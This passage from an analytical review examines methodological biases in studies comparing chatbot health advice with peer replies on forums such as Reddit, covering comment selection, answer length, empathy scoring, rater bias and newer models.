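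Averaging the comments, as Ni and colleagues did, doesn't solve this. If five carers each contribute a different useful point, the average comment contains only one of the five points a reader would get from the thread. Follow-up questions and messages of thanks also lower a forum's average, although they are part of what makes it useful. All of this favours the chatbot on completeness. But harmful advice also builds up over a thread, so judging comments singly can make a forum look safer than it is.

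The dermatology study used the top-voted Reddit comment, but popular comments can be wrong, as Gunawardene found on the eye forums. A better-informed reply may have been further down the page, in which case the study underrated the advice on Reddit.

Votes do partly track quality, though. Kumar and colleagues' raters preferred the top comment to the 90th-percentile one on every quality. In the opioid communities, some unpopular comments advised quitting opioids abruptly or using kratom, a herbal drug, instead of approved medication. If voting pushes the worst advice out of sight, testing only the top comment makes a forum look better than its average reply. It isn't clear which effect was larger in the dermatology study.

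These studies leave out unanswered questions, which favours the forums. Ni and colleagues included only posts with at least one reply, and the other comparisons used posts that had comments to rate. Chandra and colleagues cite research in which almost 35% of posts on health-related subreddits went unanswered. At that rate, if 60% of top comments were good enough (an invented figure), about 39% of people who posted would get a good enough answer. Aflatooni and colleagues also chose popular posts, which probably attract better replies than ordinary ones.

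### Long, tidy answers and recognisable style

Longer, neater answers can score higher even when their advice is no better, and length accounted for some of ChatGPT's lead in the study by Ayers and colleagues. The forum comparisons didn't match answers for length, which favours the chatbots.

Kumar and colleagues ran a second experiment that helps show how much presentation matters. They used an LLM to look for gaps in the top Reddit comments on 25 of the posts and revise the comments, with instructions to keep the writer's voice and message. They did the same with GPT-4o's answers. Forty-nine new raters then compared four edited versions of the advice for each post, two of which also drew on raters' earlier criticisms.

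The Reddit comments that the LLM had revised by itself came out best overall, just ahead of the GPT-4o answers revised in the same way. GPT-4o's revised answers led on long-term benefit. Since light editing was enough to make human advice competitive, some of the original gap was probably due to presentation. The experiment can't show how much, because the LLM may have added missing content as well as tidying the prose. (The revisions based on raters' criticisms did no better, and for Reddit comments they came last.)

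*Cancer-Myth* (2025) uses a design that removes some of the chatbots' advantages. Three cancer doctors rated answers to 25 questions from the website of CancerCare, a support organisation, without knowing who had written them. The researchers asked the models for answers about as long as the human ones, which averaged 237 words, and removed phrases like "As an AI chatbot". The doctors rated each paragraph of advice as well as the whole answer, so a mistake in one paragraph didn't have to lower the ratings of the others. Medical social workers wrote the human answers, so this isn't a comparison with peers, but the same method would work with forum replies.

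Patients see chatbots' answers at full length, so cutting them to match the length of peer answers can make a chatbot look worse than it is, for example if the extra 150 words contain a useful warning. Matching lengths is suitable for testing who gives better advice per word, but comparing answers at their natural length better predicts what a patient will get.

Automated scores of warmth probably favour chatbots too. Saha and colleagues measured empathy with software trained on people's reactions to news stories. ChatGPT often opens with lines like "I'm really sorry you're going through this", which such software can easily recognise as empathetic. The software may miss the kindness in "Last week my mum did the same thing", although another carer might find it more comforting.

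Raters can often tell which answers come from a chatbot without being told. In Kumar and colleagues' first experiment, raters later marked about one in five human comments as AI-written, and the chatbots' answers far more often. This could push scores either way, since some raters distrust AI and others expect it to be better. These raters still preferred the chatbots' answers. In the dermatology study, the bias more likely favoured ChatGPT, because the authors had predicted that it would do better, two of them did the scoring, and the paper doesn't mention hiding the source. Hiding it might not have helped much, since formatting such as the seven numbered headings in one answer could have revealed it.

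### Clinical standards and outdated models

Dermatologists are the right people to judge whether a treatment works, but they are less well placed to judge which answer would help someone get through the night with a cracked lip. Aflatooni and colleagues counted ChatGPT's frequent advice to see a dermatologist as a strength, which it is from a doctor's point of view, but someone who has already seen three dermatologists may be on Reddit for something else. Clinical raters are therefore likely to favour the chatbot on appropriateness, though this bias is much less of a problem for ratings of accuracy.

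Ni and colleagues used a clinical standard, scoring answers higher for resembling a physician's. They gave the physicians and the chatbots the same instructions, which may explain some of the resemblance between their answers.

Newer chatbots would probably get better ratings than the ones in these studies, which were GPT-3.5 for dermatology and versions of GPT-4 for caregiving and mental health. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* tested slightly newer models, comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with Reddit replies marked as coming from physicians. Gemini got more than 90% favourable ratings in nine of ten areas, and GPT-5 did so in seven. The physicians' replies got at least 45% unfavourable ratings in nine of the ten. Both chatbots did poorly on references. The Reddit replies weren't from peers, but these results make it unlikely that newer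 models have lost GPT-3.5's lead over Reddit's skin forums.

Newer models may have improved less at giving advice than in medical knowledge, since raters in the self-discipline study liked GPT-4o's answers at least as much as GPT-5's. The ability to read images has probably made a bigger difference for skin conditions. Aflatooni and colleagues had to exclude every post with a photograph because GPT-3.5 couldn't process images. Their study therefore didn't test the chatbot on the questions it was worst equipped to answer, which current models could attempt.

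The chatbots may also have benefited from training on the forums. Many of the posts in the mental health and opioid studies were several years old, so a model's training data could have included the same questions and the members' replies. A chatbot wouldn't have that advantage with a new question from the woman with arthritis.
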